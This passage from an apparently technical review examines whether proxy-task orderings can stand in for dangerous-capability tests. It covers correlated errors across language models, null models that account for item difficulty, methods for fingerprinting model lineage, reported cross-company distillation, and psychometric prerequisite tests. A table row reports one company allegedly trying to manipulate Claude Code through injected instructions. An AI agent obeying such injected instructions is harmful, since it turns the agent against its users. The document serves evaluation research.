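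### Forecasts, ten benchmarks and an audit of 18 models

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked at forecasts instead of exam answers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 already resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

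Much of this correlation comes from the definition of error, because both models' errors include the same outcome. Suppose two people independently write down random numbers around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the questions resolve to yes. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts a variance of 0.04, so the two people's errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. Spiro notes that earlier research put the typical correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, but a fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions. A better test would correlate forecasts separately for the questions that resolved to yes and those that resolved to no. The résumé result has the same weakness, since Kim and colleagues subtracted the same human ratings from both models' scores.

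Tieman and Markou (2026) use a more careful baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models, which make 703 pairs, on ten benchmarks and had each model answer every question five times. For each pair, they took the cases in which at least one model was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They estimated the rate expected by chance from how often the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same question matched. A wrong option that tempts many models therefore raises the baseline as well as the count.

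Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs of models would make the same mistakes. They had each model write 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts unrelated to the benchmarks, then compared the texts using a file compressor. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement after shuffling the bytes of each text, so that they could remove the similarity that came only from how often each character appeared. Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers, with a rank correlation of −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjusting for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, although the interval included zero on six. They obtained the intervals for individual benchmarks by resampling whole models,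 which avoids the problem with Kim and colleagues' standard errors. They based the overall interval on how much the ten benchmark results vary.

The excess agreement fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 among those with the least similar. If violations had a correlation of that size, the 1/r ceiling from the previous section would limit any sample to the equivalent of 6 to 12 independent models. However, the baseline may be too low. It allows for tempting wrong options, but it uses the models' overall error rates to calculate how often both should be wrong, as if all questions were equally hard. If half the questions on a test were trivial and half were beyond every model, any two models would fail exactly the same half. Under the baseline, both would be wrong on only a third of the questions that at least one of them missed, so the rest would count as excess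 agreement.

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, do adjust for this. They gave 1,000 biology and psychology questions to 18 models from six families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. For each pair of models, their test has four steps:

1. Measure each question's difficulty as the share of the other 16 models that failed it.
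2. Estimate how each model's own failure rate rises with this difficulty.
3. Multiply the two models' failure rates on each question to get the expected number of shared failures, and subtract this from the actual number. Shared failures on easy questions get more weight, because they are harder to explain.
4. Simulate independent models with the same failure rates to see how often they would produce an excess as large.

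Significant excesses remained, especially within the Llama family. They also appeared between companies, for example among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. Models from the same period seem to resemble each other. Kuai and colleagues suggest shared training signals or design choices as possible causes, but they did not identify which, if any, was responsible.

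Sixteen models give only a rough measure of difficulty, and this makes independent models look dependent. Suppose every question in a set appears to have a failure rate of 50 percent, but the true rate is 30 percent for half of them and 70 percent for the rest. Two independent models will fail the same question 29 percent of the time, not the expected 25 percent. A second test by Kuai and colleagues checks whether two models choose the same wrong option, and it has a similar problem. If only one other model fails a ten-option question, their formula puts the chance of a match at 12 percent, even if nearly every model that fails it would choose the same option.

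The test can also err in the opposite direction. If all 18 models learned the same mistake from the same web pages, the other 16 fail the question too, and the test wrongly classifies it as hard.

### Adding difficulty to the null model

Two unrelated models can appear similar because some questions are harder than others. For example, if each passes 95 percent of the easy half of a test and 25 percent of the hard half, both have an accuracy of 60 percent. From accuracy alone, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 52 percent of questions, but the actual figure is 76.5 percent. On a scale like Goel and colleagues' that counts only whether each answer is right or wrong, their similarity is 0.51.

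In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested whether difficulty could explain the published results. They reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards, with 72 models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face. For each leaderboard, they fitted an item response model that estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty and a discrimination for every question. They then subtracted the fitted probability of a pass from each actual result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and checked whether these residuals were correlated between models. A positive correlation means that two models succeed and fail together more often than their abilities and the questions' difficulties predict.

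Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models missed, so their result depends on which wrong options attract models, not on how often models fail. To account for this, Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item. A model gets an item right by choosing the option if it is correct or by not choosing it if it is wrong, so a tempting wrong option counts as a difficult item.

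One paper compared four null models: Kim and colleagues', Goel and colleagues', an item response model with all difficulties set equal, and a full item response model that lets difficulty vary between questions. Under the three that ignore differences in difficulty, the correlations between the tested models were strong. Under the full model, they were much smaller, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. The simplest interpretation is that the tested models resemble each other mainly because they face the same easy and hard questions.

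But part of this drop is built into the method. Fitting a separate difficulty for each question makes the residuals on that question add up to roughly zero across the models, so if some models did better than predicted, others must have done worse. When residuals add up to zero and have similar variances, the average correlation between two of the n models is about −1/(n − 1), which is −0.014 for 72 models and −0.11 for ten. No population of models could show a high average correlation under this null model, so a low average isn't evidence of independence. The correlations can still show which models are closer to each other than to the rest.

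### Why a uniform population looks independent

Five copies of a model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly will all be right or all be wrong on each question. Under a null model that accounts only for accuracy, they are clearly dependent. If the null model also includes question difficulty, the best fit is that 60 percent of the questions are extremely easy and 40 percent extremely hard. Five independent models would also all succeed or all fail on such questions, so the test finds no excess agreement. Adding five unrelated models that solve some of the "hard" questions and miss some of the "easy" ones moves the estimated difficulties towards the middle. The copies' perfect agreement would then be unlikely if they were independent.

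Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows the same effect in real data. They began with only the OpenAI models on HELM, which probably share much of their design and training, and found little correlation beyond noise. As they added other companies' models and refitted the difficulties, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared.

In a version they could control, Jo and colleagues trained 57 small classifiers to predict from census-style data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, 15 were small neural networks and two were logistic regressions. The forests looked independent when analysed alone, but correlations among them emerged as the other types joined the sample. With forests only, many cases also seemed very easy or very hard, whereas the difficulty estimates spread out with a more varied population.

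Finally, they added 25 artificial models, each with its own fixed chance of success on every case. No case is harder than another for these models, so including them pulls the estimated difficulties closer together. Results that the real classifiers share will then look like dependence, even if they all failed a case because it was hard. The experiment shows that the estimate depends on which models are in the sample, but adding different models doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

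### A rich enough null model explains any agreement

Besides difficulty, a null model could include several abilities for each model. Some models may be better at mathematics and others at law, and two models that are good at mathematics will agree more than you would expect from their overall accuracy. Jo and colleagues prove that such additions have no natural stopping point, because for any pattern of agreement there is some null model under which the models are independent.

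We can prove this for two models by sorting the questions into four types: both right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong. A question's type fixes both models' results, so once we know the type, learning one result tells us nothing more about the other. The results are therefore independent given the type. For m models, we need at most 2^m types, or 1,024 for ten models.

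The types in this proof restate the results, so they don't explain them. But less extreme null models can have the same effect. As Jo and colleagues gave each model more separate abilities, up to 64, the remaining correlations shrank towards zero on both leaderboards.

Researchers therefore can't choose a null model by how well it fits. Jo and colleagues advise them to use theory to decide which similarities to treat as expected, then compare results under several reasonable choices. For a difficulty ordering, part of this decision is fairly clear. The null model should include overall ability and task difficulty, because the ordering is a claim about difficulty. It should leave out any extra ability that mostly separates one developer's models from another's, since including it would absorb the relatedness the evaluator is trying to detect.

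A further theorem concerns how precisely the data determine the difficulties and abilities. Let h measure how varied the models and questions are, in whichever respect they vary least. Suppose another set of difficulties and abilities gives predictions within a small total distance ε of the best fit. Then it lies no further than

Cε / √h

from a set that reproduces the best fit exactly, where C is a constant. A population four times as varied by this measure halves the limit. In a uniform population h is close to zero, and very different difficulties can fit the data almost equally well. Varied populations therefore make the estimates more stable, but a stable estimate can still be wrong if the null model leaves out something important.

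### Clean orderings within one lineage

A uniform population also misleads evaluators about task orderings. If nearly every model passes the proxy and fails the threat task, the item response model will estimate very different difficulties for the two tasks, say −4 for the proxy and 4 for the threat task. By the formula from the first section, there should then be about one violation for every 3,000 models that pass only the proxy (a ratio of e^−8), and the evaluator would conclude that the ordering has almost no exceptions. In a more varied population, the same tasks might have difficulties of −0.5 and 0.5, which would give about one violation for every three models that pass only the proxy.

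Adding versions with different abilities does not solve the problem if they all belong to one lineage. Suppose a developer releases six successive versions of a model. The first two fail both the proxy and the threat task, the next two pass only the proxy, and the last two pass both. This looks like good evidence that the proxy is a prerequisite for the threat task. But another developer's versions might have acquired the two skills in the opposite order because they were trained on long network operations before exploit exercises. The threat task would then look like the prerequisite for the proxy. An evaluator who tested only one of these lineages would see a perfect ordering, but it would reflect only how that developer had trained its models.

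When Jo and colleagues fitted the HELM data with two abilities instead of one, the models fell along a single line that closely followed overall accuracy. This could be because one ability is enough to describe the models, which would support ranking tasks by difficulty. It could also be because the companies whose models are on HELM use similar training methods, so that no model in the sample does well on tasks the others do badly on. Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

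The most useful models to add are those that became capable in a different way, since very weak models fail both tasks and would not provide the missing variety.

### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, frontier models make mistakes largely independently, except that the same tasks are hard for all of them. The excess agreement in the earlier studies arises mostly because the null models ignore difficulty, and much of the rest may come from tempting wrong options or faulty answer keys. If so, the difficulty ordering reflects the tasks themselves, and ten models provide nearly as much evidence about it as ten independent ones would. The HELM results and the large drop in correlation once difficulty is included both fit this reading.

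Models may instead fail together because they learned from the same data or from each other. Difficulty would then only appear to explain the shared failures, because the researchers estimated difficulty from those same failures. The OpenAI models and the random forests show that this can happen.

The most useful evidence is about differences between pairs of models. Difficulty can raise agreement among all models, but it does not explain why, as Kim and colleagues found, two models of equal accuracy agree more when they come from the same company or share an architecture. It also does not explain why pairs that write similarly on unrelated prompts share more wrong answers on exams. Among models on Hugging Face, Jo and colleagues found two clusters that corresponded to the models' developers and families, not to overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. Together these results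 are good evidence that related models share more mistakes than difficulty predicts.

It is much less clear how strongly the mistakes of *all* frontier models depend on each other, and whether that dependence grows with capability. When every model in the sample gets a question wrong, the cause could be a hard question or a flaw the models share. More answers from the same models cannot show which, but several other kinds of data could.

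Evaluators could measure difficulty without relying on models by giving the same questions to people with relevant training and using their failure rates. If models still failed together on questions that people find easy, difficulty for people could not be the reason. This measure would not be fully independent, because models learn from human writing and may copy human mistakes. Spiro compared the average bias of human and model forecasts across five subject areas and found a correlation of 0.87 for questions resolved before ChatGPT's release. With only five areas, this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that models inherited some biases from people.

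Researchers could also take a question on which many models choose the same wrong option and reword it, or replace that option, while keeping the underlying problem equally hard. If the models failed because the problem is hard, most should still fail. If they failed because they had all learned the same false association from their training data, many should now succeed or at least give different answers from one another.

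The most direct evidence would come from capable models whose developers can document that they used different data and did not train on each other's outputs. If the same questions were hard for these models as for the rest, the first reading would be much better supported. Evaluators could also compare the difficulty of the proxy and the threat task separately within each lineage. An ordering that appears in several lineages with documented separate origins is more likely to hold in the next one. For this comparison, evaluators need each model's result on each question, which Goel and colleagues urge developers to publish alongside benchmark scores.

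## Finding out which models descend from or imitate others

Evaluators need to know which models are related before they can compare a task ordering across separate lineages. Developers document some of these relationships. Meta, for example, reported that it made two small Llama 3.2 models by pruning a larger one (removing parts of it). Many frontier developers disclose much less, so researchers have to infer the relationships from the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or from the text they generate.

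### Testing for a shared random start

A developer who trains a model from scratch first sets its weights to random numbers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models had separate random starts or inherited weights from a common one.

Each layer of a model contains thousands of small components called hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. Anyone can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing what the model computes. If two models had separate random starts, unit 17 in one has no particular reason to resemble unit 17 in the other. If a developer fine-tuned one model from the other, it usually does. The test has four steps:

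1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units. It is near 1 if most units pair with the unit in the same position, and near 0 if the positions are unrelated.
4. Work out how likely a correlation at least this high would be for independent models (the p-value), and combine the p-values from all layers.

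The p-values are exact whatever data the developers used, provided that the random start and the training method treat all hidden units alike.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. The p-value was effectively zero for all 69 related pairs. The related models included Llemma, which another team had trained on 750 billion further tokens (word fragments), more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 originally. The test also linked Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2. Comparing outputs would have been less reliable, because Code Llama, a programming version of Llama 2, differs more from Llama 2 in its next-token predictions than Amber does, even though Amber had a separate random start.

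A developer who wants to hide a copy could shuffle its hidden units, which defeats this version of the test. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that matches the two models' hidden units twice, using two parts of the layer that any shuffle has to reorder in the same way, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Its results behaved like p-values for the 141 independent pairs of models, though they are not exact p-values, and were close to zero for every related pair. This version also works on models of different sizes. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues used the test to identify which layers Meta had kept.

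The test defines independence narrowly. Two models count as independent if their random starts were independent, even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. To check this, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same dataset, with different random starts and the data in a different order. The test detected no relationship between them at any of four points during training.

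For frontier models, this definition leaves out the relationships evaluators most need to know about. A developer already knows which of its own models share a base, and it usually can't build on a competitor's closed weights unless someone leaks or steals them. Models from different companies are more likely to be related through shared data or distillation, but the test classifies models related only in these ways as independent. When the test does find a relationship, it can't show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third.

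### Building a family tree from outputs

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics that needs only the models' outputs. In their analogy, a model is a population, the beginning of a text is a gene, and the possible continuations are variants of that gene. The method works as follows:

1. Take 128 lines from recent collections of mathematics or code and cut each off after 20 to 100 characters.
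2. Have each model continue each line 32 times, and record the first four characters of every continuation. Counting characters avoids the problem that models divide text into tokens differently.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of models is from how often they choose the same continuations.
4. Convert the similarities into distances and arrange the models in a tree whose branch lengths approximate those distances.

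For two models with probabilities P₁ and P₂ of continuing text *g* with *a*, the similarity and distance are

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

D = −log S

where each sum covers all texts and continuations. Suppose there is one text with two possible continuations. The first model chooses them 80 and 20 percent of the time, and the second 60 and 40 percent. Their similarity is 0.94 and their distance 0.06. A third model that chooses them 10 and 90 percent of the time has a similarity of only 0.35 to the first, and a distance of about 1.1.

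Yax and colleagues first tested the method on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose makers had published the models' ancestry. The method recovered the true tree using the mathematical texts. Using code, it got the branches right but misplaced the root, so the order of descent was wrong.

Yax and colleagues then applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear clusters. Falcon, OPT, Pythia and some GPT-3 models were mixed together, although different organisations had made them. Yax and colleagues point out that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were each trained on a version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and suggest that the GPT-3 models were too. Such a cluster is useful to an evaluator worried about shared data, but it does not show that anyone copied another model's weights.

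The results for closed models are less reliable. Yax and colleagues could reach 31 of the 45 only through chat interfaces, which add hidden text to each prompt. They analysed these models separately because the models were not continuing quite the same texts. Claude models formed their own branch, and Google's PaLM and Gemini shared another.

A tree also cannot represent some relationships correctly. The algorithm puts every model at the tip of a branch, so Mistral 7B appears beside its descendants instead of above them. The tree cannot show the second ancestor that a model gains through distillation.

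### How similar related models are

To interpret a distance between two models, evaluators need to know what distance to expect from a given relationship. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, measured this for 32 open-weight models from nine families. They gave each model 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded the 20 tokens ranked most likely to come next, as read from a layer near the model's end. The similarity on a prompt is the number of tokens the two models' lists share, divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. If two lists of 20 share ten tokens, the similarity is 10/30, or 0.33.

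Some tokens are common whatever the prompt, so Wu and colleagues also measured the overlap between each model's answers and another model's answers to *different* prompts. They subtracted this overlap to get a corrected score.

| How the two models are related | Similarity | Corrected | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on identical data, separate weights | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
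| Two sizes from one lineage | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| Nothing documented | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

The most similar pairs are ones that Zhu and colleagues' test would classify as independent. They come from the Pythia family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained on the same data. There are only three such pairs, but other models support the result. Several organisations trained models with different architectures and tokenizers on the Pile, the text collection used for Pythia. These models' corrected similarity to Pythia, measured on final outputs, was 0.35 to 0.43, compared with 0.15 for a set of pairs with no documented relationship.

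Shared data can make two models as similar as fine-tuning does. GPT-2 and OPT, which different companies trained separately on overlapping web text, have a similarity of 0.40, about the same as a fine-tuned model and its base. Wu and colleagues note that this limits every method that uses only outputs. No score calculated from outputs can distinguish between two histories that produce the same outputs.

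The scores for the different relationships also overlap. A pair of models from the same lineage scores higher than a pair from different lineages 86 percent of the time. The scores can therefore suggest which relationships to investigate, but they are too unreliable to settle whether two particular models are related.

### A student that kept its base model's fingerprint

The pool included five models that DeepSeek made by distillation, training Qwen and Llama models on outputs from its reasoning model, R1. Each therefore has both a base model, which supplied its starting weights, and a teacher, which supplied its later training data.

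The fingerprint was much better at finding the base. Among 33 candidates, the documented base ranked first for one of the five students and second for the other four. In those four cases, a close relative, such as another version of the same base, ranked first.

Wu and colleagues looked for the teacher's influence by comparing 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1 that they treated as the teacher. Llama 3.1 8B had the same most common first token as V3 on 69 percent of the prompts. The student that DeepSeek made from Llama matched V3 on 79 percent, so it had moved closer to the teacher without sharing any of the teacher's weights.

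But several models that were not among the students agreed with V3 even more often, including Qwen3 14B (on 86 percent of the prompts) and InternLM (85 percent). As a group, the students did not differ significantly from the other models in their agreement with V3 (p = 0.13). Anyone who ranked the models by this agreement would have suspected Qwen3 before the Llama student. Wu and colleagues could see the student's shift only because they also had the model from before distillation, which usually only the developer has for a closed frontier model. One before-and-after pair also can't establish how large such shifts usually are.

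### Recognising closed models from a list of numbers

Some fingerprints work through an ordinary chat interface. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 models from 17 developers, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, to write down 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 on instinct. Models are bad at behaving randomly, and each tends toward different numbers and patterns. They trained a classifier on 3,525 of these answers and tested it on 756 others. From a single answer, it identified the model 92.7 percent of the time and the developer 97.6 percent of the time, and from four answers it identified the developer every time.

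In most of its mistakes, the classifier confused models from the same company. For example, it attributed six of the 11 test answers from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol. This fits the idea that models inherit habits from their predecessors.

The method is much less useful for mapping relationships *between* companies. Meng and colleagues defined a family as all the models from one developer, so the classifier learned to recognise company labels that people had already assigned. It also has to attribute every answer to one of 51 known models, even if the answer comes from a new model unrelated to any of them.

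### What is known about distillation between companies

Model outputs reveal little about distillation, so most of what the public knows about it comes from governments, companies and documents. In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July, the US government accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

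On September 8, the US security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Caixin Global (2026) quotes the advisory's claim that distillation is "the core" of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) list the accusations against each company.

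| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok from late 2024 to improve reasoning, writing, agent skills and specialised work such as law |
| Moonshot AI | Used Claude and GPT from mid-2025 to improve software engineering and mathematics in its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracted written reasoning and data for reinforcement learning, and tried to manipulate Claude Code through injected instructions |
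| StepFun | Extracted reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop reasoning |

The Chinese embassy rejected the accusations. Its spokesperson called them a deliberate attack on China's AI industry and objected to the politicisation of trade and technology (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*).

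A Reuters investigation in November drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that these documents describe distillation of American models as a mainstream industrial practice. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

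At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

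The American government and companies have political and commercial interests in these accusations. The papers are better evidence that distillation takes place, since Chinese researchers wrote them about their own work. But the projects they describe are small compared with what the agencies allege, and the papers can't establish how much distillation contributed to the accused companies' best models.

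The disagreement makes a large difference to an evaluator. Suppose one model from each of the six Chinese companies, and one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families, can do the threat task, and all ten pass the proxy. If each developer's training produced both skills separately, the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is 26 percent. If the six Chinese models acquired both skills from the American ones, there are only four separate cases, and the bound rises to 53 percent. This dependence exists whether or not the distillation broke any rules, and a company creates the same kind when it distils its own large model into a smaller one.

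Fingerprints don't resolve the disagreement. In Meng and colleagues' single-answer test, the classifier attributed eight answers from the six companies' models to the wrong developer, including one to Grok and none to Claude or GPT. Distillation may have had little influence on these models, or training on another model's reasoning and code may hardly affect which numbers a model picks without reasoning first. The second explanation is plausible because DeepSeek's student models kept their base models' fingerprints.

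Detecting imitation may also become harder. Help Net Security reports that the agencies advise American companies to vary their models' responses, make the style inconsistent, and send suspected accounts to weaker models without telling the account holders. If companies follow this advice, a student might learn a skill without the teacher's usual style, or learn from a different model than its developer intended, so that even the developer's record of its ancestry would be wrong.

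### Similar style, different capabilities

Evaluators want to know whether two models are likely to share a gap in their skills, such as failing the proxy despite being able to do the threat task. A fingerprint is only indirect evidence of a shared gap. Wu and colleagues compared two Pythia models less than 1 percent of the way through training. The models already resembled each other, with a corrected similarity of 0.25, even though the correct answer was among their 20 most likely tokens on only 2 percent of the factual prompts. Across the 32 models, the difference in accuracy between two models also didn't help predict whether they came from the same lineage.

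Similar outputs do carry information about capability. Yax and colleagues used their measure of similarity to predict scores on six benchmarks for model families they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.68, which accounts for about half of the variation. But a model's continuations of mathematical texts may depend partly on how good it is at mathematics, so two strong models could look related because both continue the texts correctly. And in Tieman and Markou's data, similarity in writing style explained only about 5 percent of the variation in shared wrong answers after their adjustments.

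Relatedness can also differ from one skill to another. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen models were about six times as similar to each other as to Llama models on Chinese-language prompts, but less than twice as similar on code. According to the Reuters report, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities but can help developers preserve selected skills. A developer might use a competitor's outputs to teach its model to exploit software flaws, then use its own methods to train the model on long network operations. If exploiting software flaws were the proxy and long network operations the threat task, the model would belong to the competitor's lineage on the proxy but be a new case on the threat task.

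A useful map of how models are related would record, for each pair, whether they share weights, how much of their data overlaps, and which skills either learned from the other's outputs. A single tree, or one similarity score per pair, can't represent all three. Developers hold much of this information and could give it to evaluators in confidence. But they may not know all of it, because text they collect from the web can include outputs from other companies' models. Where the records are incomplete, evaluators can calculate the bound twice, once treating models whose relationship is uncertain as separate cases and once treating them as copies.

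## Tests of prerequisite orderings on individual questions

Evaluators who know which models are separate cases still need a way to judge how closely the results follow an ordering. Psychologists and education researchers have worked on this problem since the 1940s, usually to find out whether survey answers or school skills come in a fixed order. Other researchers have recently run similar tests on language models, question by question.

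### Counting exceptions to an order

The strictest standard is Louis Guttman's perfect scale, which arranges questions from easy to hard and requires everyone who passes a question to pass all the easier ones. The prerequisite claim is this same requirement for two questions. Six questions could produce 64 patterns of passes and failures, but a perfect scale allows only seven, from none passed to all six.

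Real answers rarely fit perfectly. A coefficient by Jane Loevinger, H, measures how far they fall short by comparing the number of violations with the number that would occur if the two results were unrelated:

H = 1 − observed violations / expected violations

H is 1 if there are no violations, 0 if there are as many as chance would produce, and negative if there are more. In an example from *Mokken Scale Analysis* (van Schuur, 2003), 100 people answer two questions. Forty fail the easier one and 20 pass the harder one, so chance would produce 40 × 20 / 100 = 8 violations. Two occur, so H is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. In the opening section's table of ten invented models, chance would produce 1.2 violations and there are three, so H is 1 − 3/1.2 = −1.5. No table with the same totals could score lower, because every model that fails the proxy already violates the ordering. If the tasks were unrelated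 and the models independent, a result this bad would occur about one time in 30.

Like a correlation, H rises when evaluators add weak models to the sample. Dividing both counts by the number of models that pass the threat task gives an equivalent formula:

H = 1 − violation rate / share of all models that fail the proxy

Weak models raise only the denominator. Adding ninety of them to the ten in the table, as in the opening section, raises H from −1.5 to 0.19. When almost all the models in a sample are weak, H is close to one minus the violation rate.

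The Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken built a method of scale analysis on H. His rule of thumb is to accept a set of questions as a scale only if each one has an H above 0.3 with the rest. This rule is far too lenient for a safety case, although Van Schuur writes that it has withstood the test of time. If most models in the sample are weak, the rule would accept a proxy that nearly 70 percent of the capable models fail. Mokken's significance test doesn't solve this, because it checks whether H could be 0 in the whole population. Rejecting that possibility shows that the two tasks are related, but the prerequisite claim requires H to be 1.

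Survey researchers usually attribute violations to the questions and drop the worst ones. Mokken's procedure also builds scales by searching a pool of questions for those with the highest H. Evaluators who searched for proxies this way would need to test them on new models, and they can't drop a threat task just because it doesn't fit the scale.

### An order that reverses for strong models

One task can be easier than another for most models but harder for the best ones. Suppose a proxy has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and a threat task has difficulty 1 and discrimination 3. A model with ability 0 passes the proxy 50 percent of the time and the threat task 5 percent. A model with ability 2 passes the proxy 88 percent of the time and the threat task 95 percent. The order reverses at ability 1.5, so evaluators who tested only models below that level would find the proxy easier for every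 model.

Mokken's basic model allows such reversals. It requires only that a person's chance of passing each question never falls as ability rises. His stricter model, double monotonicity, also requires the questions to have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Researchers check this by comparing the order across subgroups, such as men and women or people with high and low total scores. For AI models, the natural subgroups are lineages and levels of capability, but each would contain very few frontier models.

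### A missing skill or a slip

An apparent violation may also be a mistake by a model that has the proxy skill. *A test of inclusion which allows for errors of measurement* (White and Clark, 1973) derives a test of the hypothesis that everyone who has one skill also has another. The test allows for such mistakes and uses two or three questions for each skill.

Asking extra proxy questions makes it less likely that a slip will look like a violation. Suppose ten models can do the threat task and all have the proxy skill, but each fails 10 percent of the questions that require it. With one proxy question, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one model fails and looks like a violation. The chance that at least one model fails every question falls to 10 percent with two questions and 1 percent with three. Researchers can also estimate how common slips are from models that pass one question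 and fail another.

This works only if a model's slips are independent of each other. A model that misreads the answer format every time will fail every question and appear to lack the skill.

A useful test must also be able to reject a wrong order. In *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, Phillips and Kane divided whole-number addition into a sequence of skills. They wrote one test that followed the sequence and another with the same questions in random order, and gave both to 111 children in grades 3 to 6. A common index, the proportion of positive transfer, supported both the intended order and the random one. Without the random version, they could have taken the index as good evidence for their sequence.

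### Prerequisites in school mathematics

Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, ran the most direct test of prerequisites on language models so far. They started from knowledge space theory, which Doignon and Falmagne introduced in the 1980s. In this theory, a person's knowledge is a set of skills, and the set must include the prerequisites of every skill in it. Someone who can solve quadratic equations, for instance, must also be able to solve linear ones. The test compared eight models with 18,066 students and had four steps:

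1. Take 4,118 mathematics questions from a log of the students' answers and give the same questions to the models.
2. Have GPT-4.1-mini label each question with the skills it requires. The labels come from a list of 480 skills in New York State's mathematics standards, for which experts had defined the prerequisites.
3. Count question A as a prerequisite of question B if every skill in A is a prerequisite of some skill in B. By this rule, the average question has 16.4 prerequisite questions.
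4. For each correct answer, calculate what share of the question's prerequisites the same model or student also answered correctly. This is the prerequisite satisfaction ratio.

| | All questions passed | Prerequisites passed | Correct answers with every prerequisite passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 29.9% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.6% | 79.0% | 20.8% |
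| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.1% | 82.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84.9% | 86.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 80B | 92.5% | 93.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 86.2% | 28.0% |
| Students | 79.6% | 93.6% | 72.7% |

The students had passed every prerequisite for 72.7 percent of their correct answers, compared with 48.2 percent for the best model. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is fragmented and lacks a human-like structure. They argue that prerequisites in mathematics should apply to any reliable reasoner. A model that fails 3 + 3 but solves 3 × 3, for example, has probably memorised the second answer.

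### How much of the gap is arithmetic

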